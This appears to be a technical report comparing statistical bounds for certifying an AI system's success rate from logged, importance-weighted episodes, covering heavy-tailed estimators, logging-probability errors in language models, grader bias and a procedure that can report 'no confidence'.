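These certificates require only independent, non-negative returns with a common mean, with no cap to choose and no data to set aside. At T = 1 the generalised binomial bound matches Student's t bound of 0.78, but has a finite-sample guarantee. At δ = 0.001 it is still 0.72. However, part of the gain at larger T depends on a few heavily weighted successes. If no success has two or more B actions, the bound is 0.59 at T = 2 and 0.39 at T = 3.

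Zhu and Duchi measured how often each method detects a mean above 1, using six distributions, one with infinite variance, and 1,024 runs per setting. The generalised binomial test and the combined test detected such a mean substantially more often than the other valid methods, including betting with predictable stakes and Anderson's bound. For the five distributions with finite variance, their detection rates were close to that of Student's test by 1,000 records. None of the six distributions consisted of importance-weighted scores, so the size of the advantage on real logs is uncertain.

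Both new tests are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Predictable bets, which depend only on earlier records, stay valid as the log grows, but Zhu and Duchi show that this makes small gaps between the true and claimed means harder to detect. When the gap shrinks like 1/√n, the best fixed-size tests detect it with a useful probability, whereas any test that remains valid at every sample size detects it no more often than its error rate. The fixed-size tests are therefore the better choice for a finished log, and predictable bets are useful mainly while records are still arriving.

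## Coverage, tightness and assumptions compared

The best bound for a log depends on what the evaluator knows about the weighted returns and on how heavy their tails are. In the table below, the leading constant is the number that multiplies σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) in the margin when δ is small and n is large. All the methods also need independent records and correct logging probabilities.

| Method | What the evaluator must know | Guaranteed at finite n | Leading constant | Bounds | Fixed in advance | If the assumption is false |
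|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible return b | yes | √2, plus a term in b/n | lower and upper | nothing | one return above b can push the bound past V |
| Cantelli | a limit on σ | yes | none, the margin grows like 1/√δ | lower and upper | nothing | the margin is too narrow |
| Capped returns | returns are never negative | yes | √2 with the σ of the capped returns, plus a term in cap/n | lower only | the cap | rare negative returns missing from the log make the bound too high |
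| Median-of-means | a limit on σ, for the margin | yes | √32, about 5.7 | lower and upper | number of blocks | the margin is too narrow, the estimate is unaffected |
| Catoni | a limit on σ, for the estimate and the margin | yes | √2, about 1.4 | lower and upper | λ | the margin is too narrow and large returns count too little |
| Trimmed mean, split log | a limit on σ, for the margin | yes | 9√2, about 12.7 | lower and upper | number of records to trim | the margin is too narrow |
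| Harmonic weights | E[w²], and scores of size at most 1 | yes | 3.0, with √E[w²] in place of σ | lower and upper | λ | the margin is too narrow |
| Self-normalised bound | the logging policy, and that each context has exactly one right action | yes | no simple form | lower | nothing | the allowance for bias may be too small |
| Generalised binomial | returns are never negative | yes | no simple form | lower only | nothing | as for capped returns |
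| Student's t | that σ is finite | no | √2 in the limit | lower and upper | nothing | even with finite σ, coverage can fail when rare returns are missing |

A certificate needs σ whether it uses Catoni's estimator or median-of-means, and with the standard proof, median-of-means needs about 16 times as many records to match Catoni's margin. Van Parys and Zwart describe the two estimators as complementary because Catoni's has the better constant and median-of-means can be computed without σ, but the second advantage doesn't help with a certificate.

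Some assumptions are also much easier to check than others. The scoring rule shows whether returns can be negative, but nobody can verify a limit on σ from the log. The limit must also be fairly accurate to be useful. At T = 1, Catoni's bound falls below the capped bound if the assumed σ is more than 1.5 times the true one.

A known range is easy to defend but often too wide to be useful. Chandak and colleagues point out that even if the logging policy gives every action a probability above 0.1, weighted returns can be on the order of 10¹⁰ after ten steps.

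### Why the ranking reverses

The next table collects the lower bounds for the running example, with 10,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and a true success rate of 0.85.

| Method | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni | 0.74 | 0.28 | vacuous |
| Capped returns | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Median-of-means, standard proof | 0.40 | vacuous | vacuous |
| Cantelli | 0.65 | vacuous | vacuous |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.68 | vacuous | vacuous |
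| Anderson | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Catoni on capped returns | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best bet in hindsight | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Generalised binomial | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Catoni's estimator does better than capping at T = 1 but worse at T = 2 and T = 3. At T = 2, episodes with two B actions account for 98% of the second moment of the weights, although a log contains only one such episode on average. Catoni's margin is 0.57 because it includes their full variance. A cap of 25 removes nearly all the value of those episodes, a loss of 0.21, but it reduces the standard deviation of the returns from 23.3 to 3.2. The remaining margin is then only 0.11. At T = 3, the loss from capping is 0.42, and the standard deviation falls from 117 to 2.

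A rough calculation shows where the ranking changes. Suppose that successes of one rare kind have probability p and weight w, and dominate the variance. They contribute h = pw to the expected value, and capping loses nearly all of h. Their variance is about pw², or h²/p. A log contains k = np of them on average, so Catoni's margin is about

h · √(2 ln(1/δ) / k)

This is smaller than h when k is above 2 ln(1/δ). Catoni's estimator therefore needs about 6 successes of the rarest important kind at δ = 0.05, and about 14 at δ = 0.001.

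In the example, the change comes slightly earlier, at about four successes, because the capped bound also has a sampling margin. Logging that many successes takes about 50,000 episodes at T = 2 and between four and five million at T = 3, and capping is better for shorter logs.

The table also makes Catoni's estimator look better than it is at T = 2, because Catoni's bound drops to 0.07 in logs without a successful two-B episode, while the capped bound hardly changes.

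An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can compute both bounds at δ/2 and report the higher one. With a well-chosen cap, this gives 0.73, 0.52 and 0.36, at most about 0.01 lower than if the evaluator had known the better method beforehand.

### The effect of δ

A smaller δ changes the order of the methods that rely on σ. The table shows their lower bounds at T = 1, with the capped bound for comparison.

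| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Catoni, same λ for every δ | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Capped returns | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Median-of-means, overestimates only | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Median-of-means, standard proof | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cantelli | 0.65 | 0.40 | vacuous | vacuous |

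Cantelli's inequality gives a much tighter bound than standard median-of-means at δ = 0.05, but a looser one once δ falls to about 0.006, and it becomes vacuous at about 0.003. Between the first and last columns, its margin grows by a factor of 23, while the margins of Catoni's estimator and standard median-of-means grow by a factor of about 1.75. Catoni's estimator has the smallest margin of the three for any δ below about 0.28, which includes every confidence level that a certificate would use.

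Protection against heavy tails widens the interval only slightly when the data are light-tailed. In one of Wang and Ramdas's experiments, with 250 normally distributed records, Catoni's interval was almost the same width as the Chernoff interval, which is valid only for light tails.

The second row uses an alternative from Catoni, who also proves a guarantee for λ = √(2/(nσ²)), which does not depend on δ. The margin is then about

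(1 + ln(1/δ)) · σ / √(2n)

The margin grows with ln(1/δ) instead of its square root. In return, the evaluator can report one estimate with a valid margin for each confidence level. At δ = 0.05, the wider margin lowers the bound by only about 0.02.

At T = 2, the case for capping is stronger at smaller δ. The capped bound falls from 0.53 at δ = 0.05 to 0.44 at δ = 0.0001, while Catoni's bound is 0.14 at δ = 0.01 and vacuous at δ = 0.001.

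An evaluator who compares many candidates often needs a very small δ, because the total error probability is split among them. With 500 candidate systems and a total of 0.05, δ is 0.0001 for each. Catoni gives a more extreme example, choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which can be done in about 17 trillion ways. If each choice were a system with the return distribution of T = 1, Catoni's estimator could still certify 0.48 for the chosen one, while the capped bound would be about 0.08 and standard median-of-means would be vacuous.

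An evaluator can also start from the performance level that a release requires and calculate how confident the log allows them to be that the system meets it. Thomas and colleagues give a formula for this, which inverts their capped bound. At T = 1, with a cap of 50, a typical log supports a success rate of at least 0.5 with an error probability of about 0.00002. The evaluator has to fix both the required level and the cap before looking at the scores.

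### What simulations show about coverage

A proof of coverage has to hold for the worst distribution that the assumptions allow, so the actual error rate is often far below δ. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, measured it for three kinds of 95% lower bound on the mean of a right-skewed gamma distribution. They used samples of 20 to 2,000 records and 100,000 trials:

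- The capped bound was never wrong at any sample size.
- Student's t bound was wrong in fewer than 5% of trials with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew.
- The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap was wrong in about 5% of trials at every sample size.

The capped bound's guarantee makes it noticeably looser than the t bound. With a true mean of 100 and 2,000 records, the formulas give a typical capped bound of about 94 and a typical t bound of about 97.

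This distribution has a much lighter tail than those in the running example, although the paper compares it to the tail of importance-weighted returns. Its kurtosis is 6, while the running example's is about 115 at T = 1. The simulation also tested only lower bounds, so it doesn't cover the t upper bound on weighted failures, which is usually wrong at T = 3.

*Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) comes closer to the weighting problem. It estimates a treatment's effect by dividing each person's outcome by the probability of the treatment they received. In its simulations with very heavy tails, the ordinary weighted average was far from normally distributed, and its t-test had a highly distorted error rate, especially in samples of 250 or more, where extreme values were more likely to appear. Estimators that trimmed a few extreme values had little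 bias and error rates close to the intended ones. But a treatment effect is a difference between two weighted averages, so extreme values can occur in both directions and trimming errors can partly cancel. Weighted success scores lack this cancellation because their extreme values are all on one side.

*Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means* (2024) constructed 95% bootstrap intervals for several means at once. Across the sample sizes and distributions tested, the trimmed mean gave the narrowest intervals while keeping high coverage. A winsorised mean, which moves extreme values inwards instead of deleting them, had higher coverage but wider intervals.

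These results are encouraging for trimmed intervals, but a certificate needs a usable guarantee for this log. Oliveira and colleagues prove that normal intervals around the trimmed mean, based on the variance of the trimmed sample, become accurate as n grows, even at very high confidence levels. Their bound on the approximation error is an unspecified constant times a quantity that has to be small. At T = 1 that quantity is more than 10, so the theorem doesn't support a trimmed interval here.

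### Small errors without a certificate

Other simulations measure only how far an estimate is from the truth. *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) compared three Catoni-type estimators with the ordinary average, using 500 records and 1,000 repetitions. One of its heavy-tailed distributions was a skewed Student's t with 2.1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is barely finite. Under heavy tails, all three robust estimators had clearly smaller errors than the average. The new joint estimator had essentially the smallest errors throughout the worst tenth of the runs. It is promising, but an evaluator can't get a valid margin from these error curves, because they depend on distributions the researchers chose and therefore knew.

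*Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) compared guaranteed bounds and actual errors for data in which each record is a vector. When the variance was finite, an elaborate version of median-of-means had a worse bound than the ordinary average. Its bound depends optimally on the variance, but the constants were too large. The paper recommends truncation as a practical alternative to median-of-means methods. Its error simulations used δ = 0.0001 to set the number of blocks, "although we are not constructing confidence intervals", so they don't test coverage at that level.

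The difference between accuracy and coverage can affect decisions. Kuzborskij and colleagues used several methods to choose among three candidate policies on eight real datasets. The policies they chose with the empirical-likelihood bound, which had come closest to the true value in their synthetic test, had average rewards between 0.21 and 0.71. Their own guaranteed bound was much looser in that test, but the policies they chose with it had average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91 on every dataset. They attribute the poor choices to the high variance of the empirical-likelihood bound. The task was also especially hard for noisy methods because the researchers had trained two of the three candidates to maximise weighted estimates of their own performance.

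### Choosing a bound

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator can defend to someone else:

- If the log is complete and returns are never negative, the generalised binomial bound is the best choice in the example at every T. Capping is a good second choice for an evaluator who wants an explicit formula that others can check easily.
- If records are still arriving, the evaluator should use a betting bound with predictable stakes, or Wang and Ramdas's Catoni-style sequence if returns can be negative and σ has a known limit.
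- If the largest weight is known and no more than about 50, betting on the weights as well as the returns can do better still. With well-chosen stakes it gives about 0.80 at T = 1, the highest guaranteed bound in the example.
- If returns can be negative and the evaluator has a sound limit on σ, Catoni's estimator is the best of the three main methods. This happens, for example, when a reward predictor adjusts the returns. If the scores themselves have a known minimum, adding a constant to them before weighting makes the returns non-negative, so the bounds for non-negative returns apply again. The shift can increase the variance, so it isn't always an improvement.
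- If harm has no known maximum but its weighted second moment has a known limit, the ordinary average with the one-sided inequality of Eshima and colleagues gives practically the same upper bound as Catoni's estimator, without the need to choose λ.
- If the variance may be infinite and the evaluator can limit only a lower moment, a generalised Catoni estimator is the natural choice. The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires a minimum sample size. With the moment scaled to 1 and an error probability of 0.01 on each side, this is about 110 records for a moment of order 1.5, but about 2,700 for order 1.2.
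- If the evaluator wants only an estimate and doesn't know σ, median-of-means is simple and robust, although strong skew can pull it well below the true value. It is never the best certificate in the example.
- If returns can be negative and the evaluator can't defend a limit on their range or moments, none of these methods can provide a certificate. A t or bootstrap interval may still be informative, but the evaluator should label its confidence level as approximate.

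## What the logs themselves must satisfy

A lower bound on the average weighted return is a valid certificate only if the expected weighted return is at most V. This requires correct weights, and most of the proofs also require independent episodes. Logs of AI systems often break these conditions, which can loosen the certificate or make it false.

### Actions the old system never took

Suppose that the logging policy in the running example always took A, while the target policy still takes B half the time. At T = 1, every logged episode then has weight 0.5, and the weighted successes average 0.425. However long the log is, the true V could be anything from 0.425, if B always fails, to 0.925, if B always succeeds.

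Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound stays valid if no score is negative, because leaving out episodes then can't raise the expected weighted return. Scoring the absence of harm is still safe for the same reason. The best upper bound it can give on expected harm is 0.575, which is the true value if B always fails.

Estimates and upper bounds have no such protection. The weighted failures average 0.075, so an upper bound computed from them would be about 0.08, but the true failure rate could be 0.575. The self-normalised estimate is 0.85 whatever B does. Betting on the weights also fails, because it requires them to average one. With the stakes from the earlier example, it would certify about 0.77 even if V were 0.425.

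Some recent bounds add the missing part to the margin. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, consider one-step decisions, a target policy that always picks the same action in a given context, and known logging probabilities. Let r be the share of logged contexts in which the logging policy never takes the target's action. For scores between 0 and 1, one of their results implies that the error in the mean is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

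(s + 1) · √(8 ln(8/δ) / n) + 2 ln(8/δ) / (3n·p_min) + r

Here p_min is the smallest positive logging probability of the target's action, and s² is the average over contexts of one divided by the logging probability of that action, with unsupported contexts contributing zero. If the logging policy takes the target's action half the time in 90% of contexts and never in the rest, the margin for 10,000 records is about 0.25. More data can't reduce it below 0.10. A one-sided certificate doesn't need the term r if it already counts every unsupported context as a failure.

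Wan and colleagues also give a version that uses a reward predictor in the unsupported contexts. This version replaces r with the predictor's error in those contexts, which may be much smaller, but an evaluator can't measure that error from the log.

A safety certificate can be badly wrong if it treats actions missing from the logs as harmless. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent in a simulated file system. The agent never took the dangerous routes. A method that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Their own method treats any action with too little data as the worst case, and it prevented the harm by forbidding about 4% of the possible combinations of situation and action.

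### Errors in the recorded probabilities

Even a small error in a logged probability can make a certificate false. If B's probability at T = 1 is logged as 0.008 instead of 0.01, the weight of B rises from 50 to 62.5. The generalised binomial bound then rises from 0.78 to about 0.87, above the true value of 0.85. The evaluator could check whether the weights average one. Here they would average 1.12, and chance alone moves that average by about 0.06, so the check would only just detect the error.

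Errors in the recorded token probabilities multiply over a sequence. If every probability is 1% off in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token reply changes by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. When the logging probabilities are too low, the weights are too high, and a system that succeeds 0.5% of the time appears to succeed 72% of the time. When the logging probabilities are too high, the lower bound is valid but useless. If the 1% errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel, and the weight typically changes by only about 25%.

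An evaluator who can limit the error to a factor of c per token can keep the lower bound valid by dividing each weighted return by cᵀ, where T is the number of tokens. With a 1% error at each step, this lowers the bound by about 3% for three actions but removes almost all of it for 500 tokens.

Sampling settings are a common source of systematic error. Most language models do not sample from their full distribution. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists four usual cut-offs:

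- top-k keeps the k most probable tokens
- top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p
- min-p keeps tokens at least a given fraction as probable as the most likely one
- ε-sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability

If the logging policy samples only from tokens within a cut-off, all other tokens get probability zero and overlap fails. If the cut-off excludes 1% of the target policy's probability at each step, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of the target policy's 500-token replies could appear in the log. No certificate based on whole-reply weights could then validly exceed 0.007.

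The cut-off also makes the surviving tokens more likely than the model's original probabilities indicate. If it removes 5% of the probability at every step but the software records the original probabilities, the weight of a 100-token reply is about 169 times too large. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) therefore recommends that the sampling software report the distribution it drew from. It also recommends storing token identifiers instead of text, because retokenizing the text can produce a different sequence.

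Recomputing the probabilities later is risky even with the original model. The inference engine, which generates replies, often does its arithmetic differently from the program that scores them. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference per token was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1.0. One such token changes the weight of the whole reply by a factor of about 2.7. Even a single engine can give different probabilities for the same request depending on how many others it processes at the same time, because the order of additions changes.

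The number format also matters. *Relax* (2026), a system for training models, measured an average log-probability difference of 0.0122 per token with the common BF16 format and 0.0016 with the more precise FP16. If all the differences had the same sign, the weight for a 500-token reply would be off by a factor of about 450 with BF16 and 2.2 with FP16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch for whole replies grew with length under BF16 and was about 24 times smaller under FP16.

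Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, are worse because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks they use. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio between two engines' probabilities for the same tokens. Their figures imply that this ratio has a second moment of about 23 per token, where perfect agreement would give 1. By this measure, two engines running the same model differed almost as much as the two policies in the running example at T = 1.

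These engine studies concern training, but certification uses the same ratios. The evaluator should record the logging probabilities during sampling and compute the target policy's probabilities with the engine and sampling settings planned for release.

Sometimes there is no correct probability to record, for example when users choose the model themselves for reasons the log omits. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with replaying the candidate models on stored prompts, is enough to identify each model's value. The large log then only reduces the estimation error.

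If the evaluator must estimate the probabilities, the guarantee usually becomes weaker. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a method for limiting the chance that a treatment rule harms a person. The guarantee holds at every sample size in a randomised experiment, where the probabilities are known. With estimated probabilities, it holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if either the probability model or the outcome model is accurate.

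### Weights measured on language models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured whole-reply weights using Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They ran each recorded reply through the models to get the probability of every token. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, compared language models with clinicians' recorded decisions for 500 patients.

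*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies systems that write N replies and release the one with the highest automatic score. A reply's weight in these systems depends only on its rank. A reply that scores better than a share u of the alternatives has weight N·u^(N−1), which never exceeds N, however long the reply is. The weight's second moment is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

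| Target policy | Records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt as the logging policy (Landesberg and Narayan) | 4,961 | 26% |
| Same model, different instructions | 4,961 | 0.6% |
| Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | 4,961 | 0.7% |
| Language model for sepsis treatment (Lee et al.) | 500 | 0.4%, or 2.1 patients |
| Best of 256 replies | 3,973 | 0.6%, or about 25 prompts |

The first row should be 100%, because all its weights should equal 1. Landesberg and Narayan suggest mismatched tokens and inconsistent software as causes of the discrepancy. For the other three target policies, they estimated a tail index, the power at which the tail falls off, between 0.13 and 0.56. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean, but correct weights can't average more than 1. So it seems that either the recorded probabilities were wrong or the sample was too small to show the real tail.

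In the sepsis study, a single patient carried about 63% of the total weight for the plain language model, even with the ratio at each step capped at 20. The cap affected 89% of the steps.

Smoothing the weights can hide the problem. Landesberg and Narayan used it to raise the effective sample size to 82–99%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as well as guessing. They attribute this to poor coverage. For the policies other than the identical copy, 19–49% of the logged replies resembled what the target policy typically writes.

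They also derive a minimum standard error. Suppose that some kind of behaviour has probability α under the target policy and β under the logging policy. The standard error of an estimate that keeps the true weights is at least

σ · α/√(βn) · √(1 + χ²)

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the score for that behaviour, and χ² measures how differently the two policies act within it. Episodes with two or more B actions at T = 3 have α = 0.5 and β = 0.0003, which gives a minimum of about 0.45. A capped lower bound avoids this minimum by giving up nearly all the value of those episodes.

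### Alternatives to whole-reply weights

Weighting each step by its own ratio avoids the long product but estimates a different quantity. Yu and colleagues point out that a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token but not the distribution of the text before it. In the running example, using only the last ratio would evaluate a system that follows the logging policy until the final step, then switches to the target policy.

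Another shortcut, which *VESPO* (2026) describes in a training method, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. This keeps the weights close to 1, but the resulting estimate can be far too high. If, at T = 3, only episodes without any B action could succeed, with the usual probability of 0.85, the true success rate would be 0.11, but the average with these weights would be 0.42.

Broad response categories are often more practical. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reweights each turn by the coach's choice of tool and style instead of its exact words. This kept the largest weights manageable, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of all weights. It assumes that the new system would write replies within a category much as the old one did. The logging probabilities also had to be estimated, and the paper makes no claim about a policy's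 long-run value.

A doubly robust estimate combines weights with a reward predictor q:

average of [predicted score under the target policy + w·(r − q)]

If the evaluator uses weights ŵ instead of the correct w, the bias is the average of (ŵ − w)·(r − q) under the logging policy. This is zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. But when both are wrong, the errors multiply. With weights 145 times too large, predictions that are only 0.01 too low would bias the estimate by 1.44.

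Even an inaccurate predictor can help. Suppose it always predicts 0.5. For pass-or-fail scores, (r − q)² is then 0.25, so the variance is at most E[w²]/4. With this variance limit, Catoni's estimator certifies 0.79 at T = 1 and 0.54 at T = 2, compared with 0.73 and 0.23 without the predictor. However, the adjusted returns can be negative, so the bound now requires overlap. If the log contained no B actions, the adjusted average would be 0.675, even if V were only 0.425.

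Using a predictor without correction is much riskier. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, intervals based only on predicted rewards never contained the true value for either of two alternative reward models.

If the new model can safely answer the logged prompts and someone can grade its answers, evaluating it on these fresh replies avoids the need for weights. Landesberg and Narayan found that fresh replies with a calibrated grader ranked 94.4% of policy pairs correctly. The best doubly robust method, which also used the logged replies, ranked 94.1% correctly, so the logged replies added almost nothing.

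### Repeated users and filtered records

Conversations with the same person are not independent records. The simplest solution is to average each user's weighted returns and treat each user as one record. With 1,000 users and ten episodes each, an evaluator who allows for perfect dependence within users has only 1,000 records at T = 1, which lowers Catoni's bound from 0.74 to 0.50. If some users have many more episodes than others, this method also changes the certified quantity from an average over episodes to an average over users.

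A log can also omit records because of their outcomes. If a company deletes half of its failed episodes, the apparent success rate rises from 0.85 to 0.92, and none of the bounds in this comparison corrects for the deletion. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where systems filter replies by score or postpone long ones. Voluntary ratings can have the same effect, so the health-coaching study modelled which users were likely to leave a rating.

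### Logging policies that learn

Many systems change their behaviour in response to earlier results, so their records are dependent. The weighted return still has mean V given everything that came before, if the log contains the probability the system used at the time. Some proofs need only this property, while others need full independence, as the table shows for lower bounds on non-negative returns.

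| Bound | Valid with missing actions | Valid if the logging policy learns | Valid with repeated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped returns | yes | no | no |
| Generalised binomial | yes | no | no |
| Anderson | yes | no | no |
| Cantelli | yes | yes | no |
| Median-of-means | yes | yes, with blocks in time order | no |
| Catoni, fixed sample | yes | yes | no |
| Catoni-style sequence | yes | yes | yes |
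| Betting on returns, predictable stakes | yes | yes | yes |
| Betting on returns and weights | no | yes | yes |

"No" means the proof does not cover the case, though the bound might still hold in practice. The methods that use σ need a limit that holds at every step, whatever happened before. If the logging policy gradually lowers B's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the second moment at T = 1 rises from 25 to 250, and the limit has to allow for the larger figure. Median-of-means works because each block, given the earlier ones, still has at most a one-in-four chance of being bad, but this argument fails if the records are shuffled.

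In agent logs, how often an agent reaches a situation depends on what happened earlier, so the number of records for that situation is random. Baheri and Wei point out that a bound for a fixed sample size is not valid when the number of records is random. They decide in advance how many visits to use and discard the rest. In one test, this forced their safety filter to forbid 50.5% of the available actions instead of 25.5%. For a log that already exists, they recommend either a bound that holds at all sample sizes or a separate set of data.

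### Repeated looks and changing users

Checking a growing log every week and stopping when the result looks good can also invalidate a certificate. Wang and Ramdas note that if the checks continue forever, at least one interval based on Chebyshev's inequality will almost surely miss the true mean. A confidence sequence avoids this problem, so the evaluator can check as often as they like and stop for any reason.

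The best confidence sequences shrink like √(ln ln n / n), only slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√n. For a few planned looks, dividing δ among them is enough. With 50 looks and δ = 0.001 for each, Catoni's estimator still certifies 0.68 at T = 1 once the log has 10,000 records.

Wang and Ramdas extend their confidence sequences to means that drift during data collection, but a log can't show how future users will differ. If 20% of users after release belong to a group absent from the log, the rest are like the logged users, and scores are non-negative, then a certified mean of at least 0.78 supports a mean of only at least 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.62 for the new population. The evaluator needs other evidence to justify the 20% figure.

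### Certifying a grader's mistakes

All these methods certify the average recorded score. If an automatic grader scores too high on average, the certificate is too high by the same amount, and collecting more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the benchmark of Landesberg and Narayan, 95% intervals based on a cheap grader's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. The "true" scores came from a stronger model, GPT-5, so they could also have been biased.

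Calibrating the grader on a small set of trusted scores raised coverage to about 95%. But a calibration that works for the old system can fail for the new one. It worked for three of the four target policies but overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini showed a significant bias when grading its own answers.

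The check therefore must use replies from the target policy. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 trusted labels for each policy. For pass-or-fail scores, the evaluator can subtract an upper limit on the share of replies that the grader wrongly passes. If people recheck 200 fresh replies and find no such mistakes, that share is at most 1.8% with 97.5% confidence. Splitting δ equally between this limit and the generalised binomial bound lowers the certificate at T = 1 from 0.78 to about 0.75. With ten mistakes among the 200, the certificate falls to about 0.68.

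If the new system can't safely produce fresh replies, the evaluator has to estimate the grader's mistakes from the log. This again requires an upper bound on the mean of a non-negative weighted quantity, so it is usually better to have people rescore the logged episodes that carry the most weight. The correction is valid only if the evaluator chooses those episodes by weight alone, without looking at the grader's scores, and counts every unchecked episode as a failure.

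## When a certificate should report no confidence

A release decision usually compares the certified lower bound with a requirement, such as a success rate of at least 0.7. If the bound is below 0.7, the system may be too weak, or it may be good enough but the logged data are insufficient to certify it. An evaluator who reports only "pass" or "fail" doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Three possible outputs

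Let q be the required success rate, L a lower bound on V and U an upper bound. The evaluator reports one of three results:

- **requirement met**, if L is at least q
- **requirement violated**, if U is below q
- **no confidence**, if neither holds or if nobody can defend the assumptions behind the bounds

For scores between 0 and 1, the capped and generalised binomial bounds can also give U. The weighted failures, w·(1 − r), are never negative, so these bounds give a lower limit on their mean, and U is 1 minus that limit. Both L and U are then valid without a variance limit, even if the log lacks some of the target policy's actions.

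L and U can each use the full δ because only one kind of mistake is possible for any given V. That mistake is reporting a violation if V is at least q, or reporting that the requirement is met if V is below q. An evaluator who also wants to publish L and U as an interval should use δ/2 for each.

For example, suppose that at T = 1 action B always fails, so V is 0.425. The weighted failures average 0.575 in a typical log. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.18, so V is at most about 0.60. The evaluator can therefore report that the system violates a requirement of 0.7.

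"No confidence" describes the evidence, not the system. Similarly, in their work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues treat calling a policy safe as a statement about our belief given the data. For example, at T = 3, systems with true success rates of 0.85 and 0.425 can produce logs that typically differ in about three of 10,000 records.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) illustrates why a refusal to certify should be treated as neither a failure nor a pass. Its method selects recorded episodes for training a policy in simulated control tasks, and uses 200 labelled episodes to certify that at most 25% of the selection exceeded a cost budget. The method issued a certificate on four of fifteen tasks. On the other eleven it refused, and trained the policy on a cautious selection marked as uncertified. Those policies stayed within budget on eight tasks and exceeded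 it on three. This evidence is indirect, because the certificate covers the training data and not the trained policy.

The same three outputs are useful when the evaluator can run the new system directly. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs. With 50 runs, the 95% interval is about 79% to 96%, and with 100 runs it is 83% to 95%, so both results are inconclusive. With 200 runs, the lower end reaches 85.3% and the agent passes. However, an evaluator who kept adding runs until the agent passed would need a method that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly.

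### The procedure

1. **Fix the plan.** Before seeing any scores, write down q, δ, the scoring rule, the population, the method and its settings, the candidate systems and the number of planned looks at the data. Estimate how often a good system would pass. At T = 1, a system with a true success rate of 0.85 would pass a requirement of 0.7 in roughly 95% of logs with the generalised binomial bound. If the chance is very low, collect different data first.
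2. **Check the records.** Find out which of the target policy's actions the logging policy could never take. Check that the log contains the probabilities actually used for sampling. A useful test is to run the logging policy through the software as if it were the target policy, because every weight should then be exactly 1.
3. **Justify the assumptions.** If the method needs a limit on the variance, derive it from the two policies or the design of the system and not from the logged returns. If no limit is defensible, use a method for non-negative returns.
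4. **Compute L and U** with the planned method only.
5. **Report** the verdict, both bounds, δ, the assumptions, and the number of candidates and looks. If the verdict is "no confidence", state the reason.

The reason a certificate reports no confidence matters because the remedy depends on it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, labels each inconclusive result as either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. More data may resolve statistical uncertainty but won't necessarily fix an incomplete audit.

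An evaluator has to report no confidence in any of these cases:

- L is below q and U is at least q.
- The logging probabilities are missing or unreliable, and nobody can limit the error.
- The planned method needs a variance limit, or a limit on the returns, that nobody can justify.
- The scores come from an automatic grader whose errors on the target policy are unknown.
- Someone changed the method, the candidates or the data selection after seeing the scores.

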